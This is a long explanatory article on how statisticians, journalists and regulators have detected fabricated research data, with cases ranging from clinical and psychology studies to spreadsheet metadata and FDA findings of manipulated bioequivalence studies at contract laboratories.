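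The groups also differed in their final digits for 14 variables. Different rounding habits might explain this if one person had recorded the treatment group and another the control group. But the report described the trial as single-blind, which Al-Marzouki and colleagues took to mean that the people recording data did not know who was in which group. Rounding would also have had little effect on the means and variances. They concluded that somebody had fabricated or falsified the data. The drug trial is a limited comparison because it has only five variables, but none of the innocent explanations they considered accounts for all of the diet trial's anomalies.

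### Sato's 33 trials

Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese doctor, published trials of ways to prevent fractures in frail patients, many of whom had had a stroke or had Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. Bolland, Avenell and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic review and statistical analysis*, examined the 33 trials they could find by Sato and his co-authors, and collected or calculated p-values for 513 baseline variables from 32 of them.

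| P-value for baseline difference | Expected share | Share in Sato's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | 21% |
| Above 0.8 | 20% | 52% |

Bolland and colleagues calculated a probability of 5.2 × 10⁻⁸² that chance would produce a distribution this uneven. Their calculation assumes that the variables are independent, but some are correlated. Bolland and colleagues replied that similar variables in one trial need not skew the p-values in the same direction in the next, so p-values pooled from many trials should still be spread roughly evenly. That seems right on average, but correlation still makes the pooled distribution vary more than the calculation allows, so the calculated probability is too small.

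Bolland and colleagues' control group is more convincing. They applied the same analysis to 918 baseline variables from 13 osteoporosis trials by their own research group in Auckland, and found a distribution consistent with chance (p = 0.07). They also cite an earlier analysis in which Carlisle compared 168 trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthetist whose work was under suspicion, with 366 trials by others. Carlisle measured how far group averages strayed from the average of the whole trial, on a scale where chance gives an SD of about 1. For age, height and weight, the SDs were between 0.55 and 0.62 in Fujii's trials and between 0.93 and 1.06 in the others. By 2018, Fujii had more than 180 retracted papers, more than anyone else at the time.

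Sato's trials also had groups of equal size unusually often, though how unusual this is depends on how patients were randomised. The groups were equal in 27 of the 30 relevant two-group trials. Allocating 50 patients by coin toss produces two groups of 25 only 11% of the time. However, researchers often randomise in small blocks, which forces the groups to be nearly equal. When Bolland and colleagues assumed blocks of four wherever the papers did not indicate another method, they expected 22 trials with equal groups, which made 27 only weakly unusual (p = 0.04).

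The p-values in Sato's trials fit fabrication better than they fit real data from which he deleted patients who made the groups look different. Someone deleting patients would mainly want to remove significant differences, those with p-values below 0.05. Cutter points out in *To catch a crook, you might try statistics* that the trials also had too few p-values above 0.05 but still towards the low end of the range.

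Other evidence against Sato's trials doesn't depend on baseline p-values. One trial supposedly recruited 500 women over 70 with Alzheimer's disease in two months. Drugs, vitamins and sunlight all appeared to cut hip fractures by 67% to 90%, far more than other researchers had found for the drugs. A men-only trial excluded patients who had taken oestrogen, using the same wording as an earlier trial in women. According to the American Academy of Neurology (2016), its journal *Neurology* had retracted three of the papers that summer after Sato admitted misconduct.

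### What raw data can settle

Bolland and colleagues had only published figures to work with. Uri Simonsohn, whose simulations first cast doubt on Dirk Smeesters's work, also started from published figures but then obtained the raw data. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012), a draft of an article that appeared in *Psychological Science*, describes the Smeesters case and that of the social psychologist Lawrence Sanna.

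Sanna's paper claimed that people behave more kindly when they are higher up. In one experiment, 15 people stood on a stage, 15 in an orchestra pit and 15 at ordinary floor level, and each poured hot sauce for somebody else to eat. The average amounts ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but the SDs (25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams) were all within 1.1 grams of each other. In samples this small, an SD typically differs from its true value by about 4.6 grams.

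Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, giving all three groups the same true SD. This assumption favoured Sanna, because any difference between the true SDs would make the observed SDs less alike. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced SDs as similar as the published ones. When he combined the paper's three experiments, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had SDs as similar as those published.

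Simonsohn had run the test because the SDs looked odd, which is the kind of after-the-fact search that Kennedy warns about, so he checked other papers. Researchers who used similar methods had reported much more varied SDs. In an earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues, the SDs in three relevant experiments were so similar that Simonsohn put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 58 billion.

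Sanna and his co-authors then supplied the raw data for the first paper, and these confirmed that the published SDs were not typing errors. Simonsohn repeated the simulations, this time drawing from the actual measurements to rule out an unusual distribution as the explanation, and the probability was still only 0.00011. In the raw data, the gap between the highest and lowest values was also nearly the same in every group within each experiment, although extreme values usually vary a great deal between small samples. The gaps were 10, 10 and 10 in one experiment, 76, 76 and 74 in another, and 28, 26 and 28 in the third.

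In Smeesters's experiment, participants took a 20-question quiz under 12 conditions. He predicted high scores in six conditions and low scores in the other six, and the means within each set of six were too similar. The individual scores in the raw data were also too evenly spread, with few people sharing the same score. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations had so few repeated scores. Smeesters suggested that he might have marked two questions wrongly, but Simonsohn replied that marking errors add random variation, and these data had too little of it. Sanna and Smeesters both resigned. Akst reports in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* that Smeesters resigned after an investigation had found evidence of misconduct in two papers.

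### Combining the checks

People who write systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials, must decide what to do with a suspect study long before anyone completes such an investigation. *INSPECT-SR*, a preprint by Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), offers them a structured tool for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. The developers first tested 72 possible checks on trials in 50 published reviews, and found that reviewers often could not carry out some and could easily misinterpret others. According to the documentation for bayesma, a software package that implements the tool, the 2025 version has 21 items in four domains. Three items concern events after publication, such as a retraction.

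*New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, an announcement from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health care, says that users of the tool do not have to assume or prove misconduct. Its developers had submitted it for Cochrane's formal endorsement. This approach suits cases like Wansink's steak ratings, where a figure is certainly wrong but nobody outside the study can tell why. A reviewer can leave an unreliable trial out of an analysis without deciding whether its authors were dishonest or careless.

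## What do copied rows and edited files look like?

Inventing hundreds of believable patients is hard, so a forger may copy existing records and change a few details. The copied values have realistic digits and correlations because they began as real data. But the copies resemble the originals more closely than records from two separate patients should. If the forger worked in a spreadsheet, the file may also contain traces of the copying in its fonts, dates and stored formulas.

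### How often honest records match

The simplest way to find copied rows is to sort the data and look for identical rows. This misses a copy if the forger changed even one value, so an analyst may instead compare every pair of patients and count how many measures match.

Suppose a trial records six blood measures for 400 patients, and any two patients have a 1 in 20 chance of matching on each measure. If the measures are independent, the chance of matching on all six is (1/20)⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. There are 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs of patients, so the expected number of complete matches is about 0.001, and even one would be surprising.

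A search for edited copies picks up more coincidental matches. If the analyst also accepts pairs that differ on one of the six measures, the expected number of coincidental matches rises to 0.14. If two measures may differ, it rises to about 7, and the search will flag genuine patient records.

Correlation has a similar effect. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) rise and fall together, so patients who match on one will often match on the other. Suppose the six measures form three such pairs, and a match on one measure always brings a match on its partner. The chance that two patients match on all six is then (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, and the 400 patients should contain about ten matching pairs of patients.

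Chance matches are also more frequent when some values are more common than others. The figure of 1 in 20 assumes a measure with 20 equally common values. If half of the patients share one value and the other 19 values divide the rest equally, two patients match 26% of the time. With six independent measures of this kind, about 26 pairs of genuine patients would match on all six.

Repeated blocks are stronger evidence of copying than scattered matches. Two patients may match by chance, but if rows 1 to 10 reappear as rows 51 to 60 in the same order, chance would have to produce ten consecutive matches. An analyst must first check how the file is sorted, because a file sorted by sex will have long runs of matching values in that column. Clerical mistakes, such as pasting the same rows twice, can also repeat a block, but the copies should be exact.

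### Copied patients in an ivermectin trial

In November 2020, six researchers at two Egyptian universities posted a preprint (a paper that has not passed peer review) on ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms. They reported that it greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19 in a trial with 600 participants. The lead author was Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University. The preprint linked to a password-protected spreadsheet, and the journalist Jack Lawrence guessed the password, 1234.

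Lawrence asked Nick Brown, one of the two inventors of the GRIM test, to examine the file. Brown (2021), in *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin*, found that rows 150 to 168 closely matched rows 184 to 202. Sex and several other columns were identical in all 19 pairs. The patients' initials were the same in some pairs and differed by one letter in almost all the others.

The evidence of copying is overwhelming because so many columns repeat over the same rows. The match in sex alone would not prove it. About 66% of the patients in this group were men, so two randomly chosen patients have the same sex 55% of the time, and two particular blocks of 19 rows would match on every row about once in 82,000 tries. But there are about 2,000 ways to choose two separate blocks of 19 consecutive rows from the group's 100, so the chance of finding such a match somewhere is roughly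 2%.

Among the severely ill patients who did not receive ivermectin, Brown found about 60 more copies, made from the records of around 32 patients. The copies repeated the misspelling "coguh" for "cough". Accidental copying is a poor explanation, because the copies differ slightly and somebody would also have had to change individual values afterwards.

The copying affected the count of deaths, the trial's most important outcome. Lawrence's *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, published by Grftr News, describes four dead patients with the initials NME, NEM, NES and NES. All were 51-year-old men with diarrhoea and the same haemoglobin level who were diagnosed on 22 May and died on 29 May. Apparent duplicates made up around half of the recorded deaths.

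The file also disagreed with the preprint. For example, the preprint reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate disease who received standard treatment, while the spreadsheet recorded none. The researchers may therefore have analysed another file. Brown thought it impossible that they had uploaded a practice version by accident, because the spreadsheet needed so much cleaning before anyone could use it. Some of its numbers contained the letter "o" instead of a zero, and it gave one patient's discharge date as 31 June.

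Research Square, which hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021, citing "ethical concerns". The researchers had not replied to Lawrence's questions when he published his report. He later added that, according to Egyptian news outlets, the country's minister of higher education had launched a review.

### When the copy is in another report

A laboratory can also reuse results from one study in a report on another. In 2024 and 2025, the FDA took action for this against laboratories that test medical devices for manufacturers.

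A report that contains copied data may look normal on its own. Suppose a laboratory implants samples of a new device in ten animals and weighs the animals afterwards. If it copies the weights from an earlier study, the digits, the average and the spread will all be realistic. Only a comparison of the two reports will reveal the copying. If two animals have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a weight, the chance that all ten weights match in order by coincidence is about 1 in 10 trillion.

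The manufacturer that commissioned the second study may never have seen the first, but a regulator that receives reports from many manufacturers can search across them. But some shared data are legitimate. A laboratory might test two devices at the same time and compare both with one untreated group of animals. That group's results would properly appear in both reports, provided that the laboratory disclosed the arrangement.

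Copying can also happen before the measurement, and then no two numbers need to match. Oliva (2015) studied emissions tests in Mexico City, where testing stations could substitute a clean car for a dirty one. The station takes a real reading from the clean car but records it under the dirty car's details. This is fabrication, since nobody tested the car named in the record.

Oliva detected the substitutions from the resemblance between consecutive readings. If a tester uses one clean car in place of several dirty ones in a row, the records will show very similar emissions for different vehicles. Repeated readings from the same car still vary slightly, so a search for exact duplicates would miss the substitutions. Regulators of generic drugs look for the same kind of resemblance between the blood-level curves of supposedly different people.

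Consecutive readings can also be alike for honest reasons, such as instrument drift during the day or a taxi company bringing in several cars of the same model. An analyst therefore needs to know how similar neighbouring readings normally are for comparable cars. Even then, a run of similar readings may show that a station tested one car in place of others, but not which car it tested.

### Mileages from a random number generator

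A 2012 paper on dishonesty reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. In one of its three studies, 13,488 customers of a US car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more than those who signed at the bottom, apparently because they were less inclined to understate their mileage. The original researchers and two colleagues later failed to replicate the paper's laboratory findings, and in 2020 they posted the data from the insurance experiment.

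Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found most of the evidence that Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, published in 2021. The first anomaly was in the distance driven between the earlier and new odometer readings. Every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further, even though 1,339 customers had driven their first car between 45,000 and 50,000 miles. A spreadsheet's random number function produces this pattern. In real data, most people should drive a moderate amount, with fewer driving very little or a great deal.

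The new readings also showed no sign of rounding. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, but in the new ones those endings were no more common than any others. The terminal-digit test would therefore have passed the invented readings and flagged many of the earlier ones.

For the first car, exactly half of the earlier readings (6,744) were in the font Calibri and half were in Cambria. Each customer in Calibri seemed to match one in Cambria whose mileage was higher by less than 1,000 miles. Data Colada concluded that somebody had copied the Calibri customers and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each copied reading. That would explain why the Calibri readings were often round numbers and the Cambria readings were not.

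Customers with four cars give better evidence of copying than customers with one, because in a file this large many unrelated customers will have one car with a similar mileage. All 22 four-car customers in Calibri had a Cambria twin that matched on all four cars. If mileages were spread evenly over 100,000 miles, a random customer's car would fall in the right 1,000-mile range about once in 100 tries, and all four would do so about once in 100 million. Data Colada also ran a million simulations designed to make the two fonts' readings for the fourth car as similar as possible, and none produced readings as similar as those in the file.

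The evidence that the data are false is about as strong as such evidence can be, but it does not show who forged them. The file's properties listed Dan Ariely, a behavioural scientist at Duke University, as its creator, and he was the only author in contact with the insurer. Data Colada said the forger could have been Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the insurance company. In a reply quoted in *A scandal in Tedhemia* (2021), Ariely agreed with the blog's conclusions and said the insurer had carried out the work. The journal retracted the paper.

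In August 2026, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, alleged fraud in another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they reported that the spreadsheets behind it were last saved by a user named "Dan Ariely". This user name is weaker evidence than a log of who changed each value. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data but said that he could not answer the questions raised from his surviving records. The paper's retraction was his second, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

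### Moved rows in an Excel file

The 2012 dishonesty paper also included a laboratory study with 101 participants, who could overstate how many puzzles they had solved and how much they had spent on travel. One group signed a tax form at the top, one signed at the bottom and one did not sign. Francesca Gino, later a professor at Harvard Business School, was responsible for the study's data. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) argued that somebody had moved participants between these groups.

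The spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by participant number, but among those who signed at the top or bottom, six rows were out of order and two others listed the same participant. These eight rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. They were suspicious because of their numbering, not their results, so the size of the effect was additional evidence.

The Excel file contained evidence of where the rows had been. A modern Excel file is a compressed bundle of smaller files. One of these, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. Excel normally adds new formulas to the end of this list. If a user enters formulas in rows 2 to 11 and then moves row 7 to row 12, Excel still calculates the moved formula between those in rows 6 and 8, so the list shows where the row used to be.

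In the study's file, participant 7 was in row 70, among those who signed at the bottom. In calcChain, however, that row's formula came between the formulas for rows 3 and 4, which is where 7 fits in numerical order, because those rows belonged to participants 3 and 10. Both were in the group that did not sign. Simonsohn and colleagues found that five of the six misplaced rows seemed to have come from a different group. The sixth had moved within its own group, which would not have changed the results. They could not explain every oddity in calcChain. The method works only on rows that contain formulas, and it cannot show who moved them.

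For another of Gino's studies, published in 2020, Harvard's investigators could compare the posted data with the file on the survey platform. Participants had rated how morally impure a networking event made them feel. Simmons (2024) counted 168 rows that differed between the two files in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*. In the group expected to feel most impure, 76 people who had answered 1 to all seven questions on the platform had answers of all 2s or all 3s in the posted data. Data Colada had already suspected this change from the posted data alone.

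Gino denies misconduct. She suggested that someone with access to her account might have altered the data on the survey platform, which would make the posted version the genuine one. She also suggested that a research assistant might have made honest errors. Simmons tested the first explanation using the words participants had written about the event. In the platform's version of the changed rows, people who gave worse ratings also wrote more negative words, but in the posted version the relationship was reversed. One participant who wrote "dirty" had not felt dirty at all, according to the posted data. This is persuasive evidence against the first explanation, because an intruder would have had to replace nonsensical answers with sensible ones. However, Gino had sued Simmons and his two co-authors for defamation, so he was not a neutral party.

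In a dispute over a third file, two recorded dates conflicted. In 2023, Gino said she had found the correct data for the 2012 laboratory study, and that Harvard had used the wrong file. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises a report on the file she found by Julian Ackert, an expert hired by Harvard. The date stored inside the Excel file showed that someone had last saved it on 23 September 2023, but the Mac's catalogue gave a date of 17 July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates, while copying it updates only the Mac's, so the Mac's date should never be the older of the two. Ackert concluded that somebody had backdated the file. Gino denied this under oath, and said she had found the genuine file among materials from her former office.

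Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026, a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. She argued that Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026). Harvard's own claim, that she defamed the university and gave it a falsified dataset, was still pending at the end of November.

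## How did regulators find fraud in bioequivalence studies?

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually runs a bioequivalence study and does not have to repeat the original drug's clinical trials. The study is meant to show that the generic delivers the drug into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Many companies pay a contract research organisation (CRO) to give the drug to healthy volunteers and measure how much of it is in their blood samples. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, lists six CROs whose data the agency has publicly questioned since 2011. At several of them, much of the evidence was in the reported blood levels.

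### The pass rule

Most studies use a crossover design, in which each volunteer takes the test product (the generic) and the reference product (usually the original) on separate occasions, in random order. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) suggests a gap of more than five half-lives, so that almost none of the first dose remains when the volunteer takes the second. A half-life is the time it takes for the drug's level in the blood to halve. For most drugs, the guidance recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per dose.

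The measurements from one dose form a concentration-time profile, a curve that rises to a peak and then declines. Analysts summarise it by the height of the peak and by the area under the curve, which reflects the total amount of drug that reached the blood. For each measure, they divide a volunteer's figure for the test product by the same volunteer's figure for the reference product to get the T/R ratio. A volunteer whose peak is 90 units on the test product and 100 on the reference has a ratio of 90%. Because each volunteer takes both products, differences between people in weight or metabolism largely cancel out.

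The analysts then average the logarithms of the ratios and convert the result back to get the geometric mean. They calculate a 90% confidence interval around it, using a method that captures the true ratio in 90% of studies. In the standard analysis, a study passes only if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125% for both the peak and the area. A product with a ratio near 100% can still fail if the volunteers' ratios vary widely or there are too few volunteers, because the interval will be too wide.

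The two limits are reciprocals (1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25), so the conclusion is the same whichever product the analyst calls the test. Swapping the labels inverts the ratio, so 71% becomes 141%. A dishonest laboratory can swap labels to cancel out a bad result.

### Turning a failure into a pass

*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes a scheme that regulators had documented in earlier cases. Someone analyses the first part of the study and sees that the product is likely to fail. The laboratory then retests earlier blood samples and reports the results as those of later volunteers, with the test and reference labels swapped.

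Suppose a study has 24 volunteers and the first 12 have a ratio of 71%. If the laboratory reuses their blood samples for the other 12 and swaps the test and reference labels, the second half will have a ratio of about 141%. The ratio for the whole study will be close to 100%.

If the early look comes after 16 volunteers, swapping the labels for the last eight brings the overall ratio to only 89%. The laboratory can make up the difference by diluting the samples it labels as reference to lower their concentrations by 29%. That raises the ratio for the last eight to 198% and the overall ratio to 100%.

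The test-to-reference ratios in manipulated data may change direction part-way through. Supposedly different volunteers may also have almost identical curves, because the curves came from the same blood. Other schemes leave neither sign. For example, *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) lists laboratories giving volunteers only the reference product, so that both doses would produce genuine, varied curves with a ratio near 100%.

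### Panexcell's 24 volunteers

The FDA inspected Panexcell Clinical Lab, a contract research organisation in Navi Mumbai, India, in November 2019. In one study, the ratios seemed to shift at the midpoint, so the inspectors asked the firm to analyse the two halves separately. The FDA published the results in a letter to Panexcell in September 2021.

| Volunteers | Peak: T/R ratio (90% interval) | Area: T/R ratio (90% interval) | Result |
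|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 71.26% (64.78–78.38) | 85.41% (78.45–93.00) | Fails |
| 13–24 | 141.80% (124.27–161.82) | 126.89% (115.81–139.04) | Fails |
| All 24 | 100.52% (86.88–116.31) | 104.11% (94.97–114.12) | Passes |

The peak ratio for all 24 is the geometric mean of the ratios for the two halves, √(0.7126 × 1.4180) = 1.005. But the test product doesn't appear to match the original in either half, since its peaks were about 29% lower than reference peaks in the first half and about 42% higher in the second.

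The ratios in the second half are also close to the inverse of those in the first. Exchanging test and reference for the first 12 volunteers would give a peak ratio of 140.3%, almost the same as the 141.80% reported for the other 12. The area ratios match less closely, at 117.1% after the exchange and 126.89% as reported. Exchanged labels would give figures much like these, but group averages alone cannot show how the laboratory produced the data.

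Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap between the two peak ratios. Judging by the published intervals, the gap is more than seven standard errors, which genuine data would produce less than once in a million studies.

An investigator can see the shift by plotting the cumulative ratio. The horizontal axis counts the volunteers in order, and the vertical axis shows the geometric mean of all the ratios so far. In a genuine study, the line jumps around at first, because each new volunteer has a large effect on an average of only a few ratios, and then settles near its final value. If every Panexcell volunteer had had the average peak ratio for their half, the line would have stayed at 71% for the first 12. It would then have climbed to 82% after volunteer 15, 90% after volunteer 18, 96% after volunteer 21, and 100% only with the last volunteer.

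### Searching for a change of direction

Regulators have extensively used Fuglsang's Buster routines, a set of programs, to draw plots of this kind. The programs track the cumulative confidence interval and the mean squared error, which measures how widely the volunteers' results scatter. Swapping labels partway through a study moves the average towards 100% but makes the ratios vary more. In the Panexcell study, the 90% confidence interval for the peak ran from about 87% to 116%. If all 24 volunteers had varied only as much as those within each half did, it would have run from about 93% to 109%.

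Fuglsang also suggests a runs test, which records whether each volunteer is above or below the study's average and counts the unbroken stretches of volunteers on the same side. With 12 volunteers below and 12 above in random order, there should be about 13 stretches. If the first 12 are all below and the last 12 all above, there are only two stretches, a result that random order would produce about once in 1.35 million studies.

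Real data rarely separate so cleanly, and the runs test does not account for how far each volunteer is from the average. Schütz warns that the test has low power, so it often misses a real change. *Bust the Buster*, a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, describes an experiment that multiplied a dataset's test-product results by 0.8 in the first half and by 1.25 in the second. The manipulation was obvious in several plots, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The plots may not reliably reveal milder manipulation, according to the post.

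### Searching for matching curves

In another Panexcell study, several pairs of volunteers had nearly identical curves. One such pair is weak evidence of fraud, because 24 volunteers with two doses each give 1,128 possible pairs of curves. In *Analytical Data Integrity*, an FDA presentation that uses modified data as examples, Scheibner accepts that one matching pair could be a coincidence but doubts that 18 could be.

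Fuglsang's SaToWIB routines score every pair of curves for numerical similarity and rank the pairs, so an analyst can inspect the closest ones first. Diluted copies are harder to find. If a laboratory dilutes every sample from one dose by half, the concentrations no longer match the original values, but the curve keeps its shape. Schütz therefore also looks for curves whose concentrations are highly correlated. But genuine curves for the same drug also rise and fall together, and he leaves open how strong a correlation should count as suspicious.

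FDA reviewers use software to look for matching curves and unusual trends in the ratios. The agency has a tool called DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny). According to an FDA description that Schütz quotes, the tool is effective, but blood curves may be too complicated for a single statistic to describe. The agency planned to address this with machine learning.

Reviewers also compare a suspect study with studies of the same drug at other laboratories, as Ren explains. This seems the most useful check, because the drug itself is unlikely to explain matching curves that are common at only one laboratory.

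### What the laboratories said

Panexcell said its investigations had found nothing to explain the anomalies and argued on several grounds that the data were normal. Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, used some of the same arguments when the FDA challenged five of its studies in 2024.

Panexcell argued that the drug in the 24-volunteer study was known to be highly variable. The FDA replied that high variability made it less likely that the ratios would form two distinct groups in sequence, since high and low ratios should have been mixed together. The objection to the matching curves was that the data varied too little. Panexcell said that in some other studies, people differed less from each other than the same person differed between doses, which made overlapping curves more likely. The FDA answered that the likelihood of an overlap depends on both kinds of variation combined, so overlaps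 should still have been infrequent.

Panexcell also pointed out that other measures, such as the time of the peak and the half-life, showed no unusual trend. This is weak reassurance, because diluting all the samples from one dose by the same proportion does not change either one, and swapping the labels of two similar products would barely affect them.

Panexcell argued that randomisation can occasionally concentrate unusual results in one group, and suggested an unknown interaction between the product and the volunteers. The FDA dismissed the interaction as conjecture. It had also found similar anomalies in eleven other studies, which made chance a less plausible explanation than it might have been for a single study.

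Both firms removed the suspect volunteers and showed that the studies still passed. For one study, Synapse tried five combinations of included and excluded data, although the second of two cohorts failed on peak concentration when analysed alone. The FDA objected that none of this explained how the matching curves had arisen. The objection seems right, because reanalysis can show that a study passes without the suspect data, but if a laboratory falsified some results, its remaining results are doubtful too.

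Synapse disputed the match between one pair of concentration curves by pointing to measurements that differed by 74% and 183%. The FDA compared the complete curves and found that 13 of the 15 reliable measurements differed by less than 20%. The 183% difference was between concentrations of 2.12 and 48.459 nanograms per millilitre, both below the 50.55 needed for a reliable measurement.

In the same study, one volunteer's curve on the test product overlapped peak by peak with another volunteer's curve on the reference product. The scheme Fuglsang describes would produce this kind of match. Synapse gave no explanation for it.

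### Replacing valid results

Laboratories routinely measure some samples twice to check that their method is reliable. The usual standard is that, for at least 67% of the repeated samples, the two measurements must differ by no more than 20% of their average (Subramaniam, Patel and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of Imprecision in Incurred Sample Reanalysis for Small Molecules*).

When some of Synapse's repeat measurements differed greatly from the originals, the firm blamed a processing error. It measured the samples a third time and replaced the original values. The study would have failed with the original values, but it passed with the new ones.

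The FDA found the supposed error oddly selective. It had affected samples taken around the peak but none from the later part of the same volunteers' curves, and in one run it had affected one volunteer's samples but not another's. Synapse had not systematically investigated the cause before replacing the data. Whatever happened in the laboratory, replacing data this way resembles testing into compliance (repeating a test until it passes).

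### The iron study

In another Synapse study, four groups of volunteers took iron products on dates four to six days apart. The T/R ratios for total iron exposure were 118%, 136%, 122% and 83%. After three groups, the combined ratio was 125.4% and the upper end of its interval was 134.5%, so the study was failing. It passed only when the fourth group's results were added.

Synapse said the trend was not unusual and argued that the results should be similar in each group if nobody had interfered with the analysis. The FDA agreed with that premise but pointed out that the results were not similar. Its test for a difference in the treatment effect between groups gave p < 0.0001 for total iron exposure.

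Schütz cautions analysts against treating a difference between groups as a signal of manipulation, because groups in an honest study can differ by chance. The p-value makes chance hard to believe here, although the FDA tested several measures and found no significant difference for the peak. The order of the groups adds to the suspicion, because the only ratio below 100% came last, when the study needed it. Still, the FDA said only that it could not rule out manipulation of this study.

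The study also had matching curves, though Synapse argued that they differed. Its argument relied on subtracting each volunteer's starting iron level from later measurements, which analysts do because the body already contains iron. If two volunteers both start at 100 units and later measure 106 and 101, the measurements differ by about 5%, but after subtraction they are 6 and 1, and one is six times the other. When the FDA used the original measurements, a difference of 600% shrank to 18%, and one of 400% shrank to 0.4%.

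### Testing the stored blood

Panexcell had re-measured some suspect samples and found that the new results agreed with the old ones. This did little to help its case, because if someone has replaced the blood in a tube, measuring it again will reproduce the false result.

Remeasuring samples is more useful if the blood is genuine and the laboratory falsified the measurement. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) describes an FDA investigation of a study of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The agency suspected that someone had substituted or manipulated samples from the later volunteers so that a failing study would pass. Its investigators collected 2,392 stored samples of plasma, the liquid part of blood, from the CRO's clinical site. The FDA's laboratory developed and validated its own method, remeasured the samples, and compared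 the results with the CRO's reported results.

The comparison suggested that the CRO had altered the volume of plasma it used. If a method calls for 200 microlitres and an analyst uses only 150, the instrument will detect 25% less drug, and the software will report a concentration 25% too low. The plasma left in the tube still has its true concentration, so a second laboratory that uses the correct volume will get a higher result.

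The likely purpose was to lower the T/R ratio for the peak. This is an inference from two sets of measurements. Drug breakdown in storage would not easily explain errors that favour one product, because it should affect test and reference samples about equally.

### How similar is too similar?

Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool*, note that hundreds of medicines have lost their marketing authorisations because of duplicate curves, although no formal test for duplication exists. An analyst can rank the pairs of curves in a study by similarity, but one pair will be the most similar even if all the data are genuine. Without a threshold, deciding whether curves are duplicates depends partly on judgement.

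One proposal is for laboratories to re-measure all the samples taken from some volunteers after a dose, rather than scattered samples. Comparing the original and repeated curves shows how closely two measurements of the same blood agree with that method, while comparing different volunteers shows how much curves vary between people. If the curves of two supposedly different volunteers match as closely as these known duplicates, the laboratory needs to explain why.

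With suitable measures of similarity, the known duplicates were more alike than other pairs. Fuglsang and colleagues call this a moderate first step towards a formal test, and hope that regulators can build one as such data accumulate. A dishonest laboratory could manipulate the repeats too, so the proposal's results would be more convincing if an independent laboratory measured them.

### Notes found at the laboratories

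Some of the strongest evidence came from records that laboratories had not meant to submit. Inspectors visited Semler Research, a contract research organization in Bangalore, in autumn 2015. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, they found a spreadsheet on its server that described replacing plasma from a volunteer given the reference product with plasma from one given the test product.

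At Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad, 16 pairs of volunteers in one study had nearly identical curves of drug levels in the blood. FDA inspectors found a notebook that listed 14 of those pairs. The last pair had the note "B.F." beside it, which the firm said probably meant "batch failure". The run for those two volunteers was the only failed batch in the submitted data, which ties the notebook to the study. Analysing two volunteers' samples together could explain why the notebook listed them as a pair, but not why their blood levels were nearly the same.

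Ren describes a similar notebook at an unnamed site, which may be the same one. In one study there, the site dosed two groups of volunteers a week apart. The peak ratio was 286% for the first 30 volunteers and 32% for the other 56. The two products' average peaks nearly swapped between the groups. The test product averaged 1,342 nanograms per millilitre in the first group and 465 in the second, while the reference product averaged 416 and 1,094. The combined ratio would be about 69%, which fails, so these figures alone fit an accidental mix-up as well as a deliberate exchange.

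The site's other studies made an accident less plausible. FDA reviewers found more unusual trends and matching curves, but did not see them in other laboratories' studies of the same product. They also found studies that had failed elsewhere with more volunteers but passed at this site with fewer. A smaller study is normally less likely to pass, because its confidence interval is wider.

Sometimes an insider points inspectors to the evidence. Schütz notes that whistleblowers supplied details in the cases of GVK Bio, which he dates to 2014, and the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy.

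### What happened to the medicines

The FDA rejected all of Panexcell's and Synapse's studies, including those with no visible anomalies. Panexcell had checked two other studies and found nothing wrong. The FDA agreed but still rejected them because the firm had not explained the false data in other studies. This is hard on a drug company that paid for an honest study. One participant in *Questions about data manipulation*, a discussion on the same forum that discussed Buster, warned that a company whose own study shows no signal can still get into trouble if the laboratory manipulated others.

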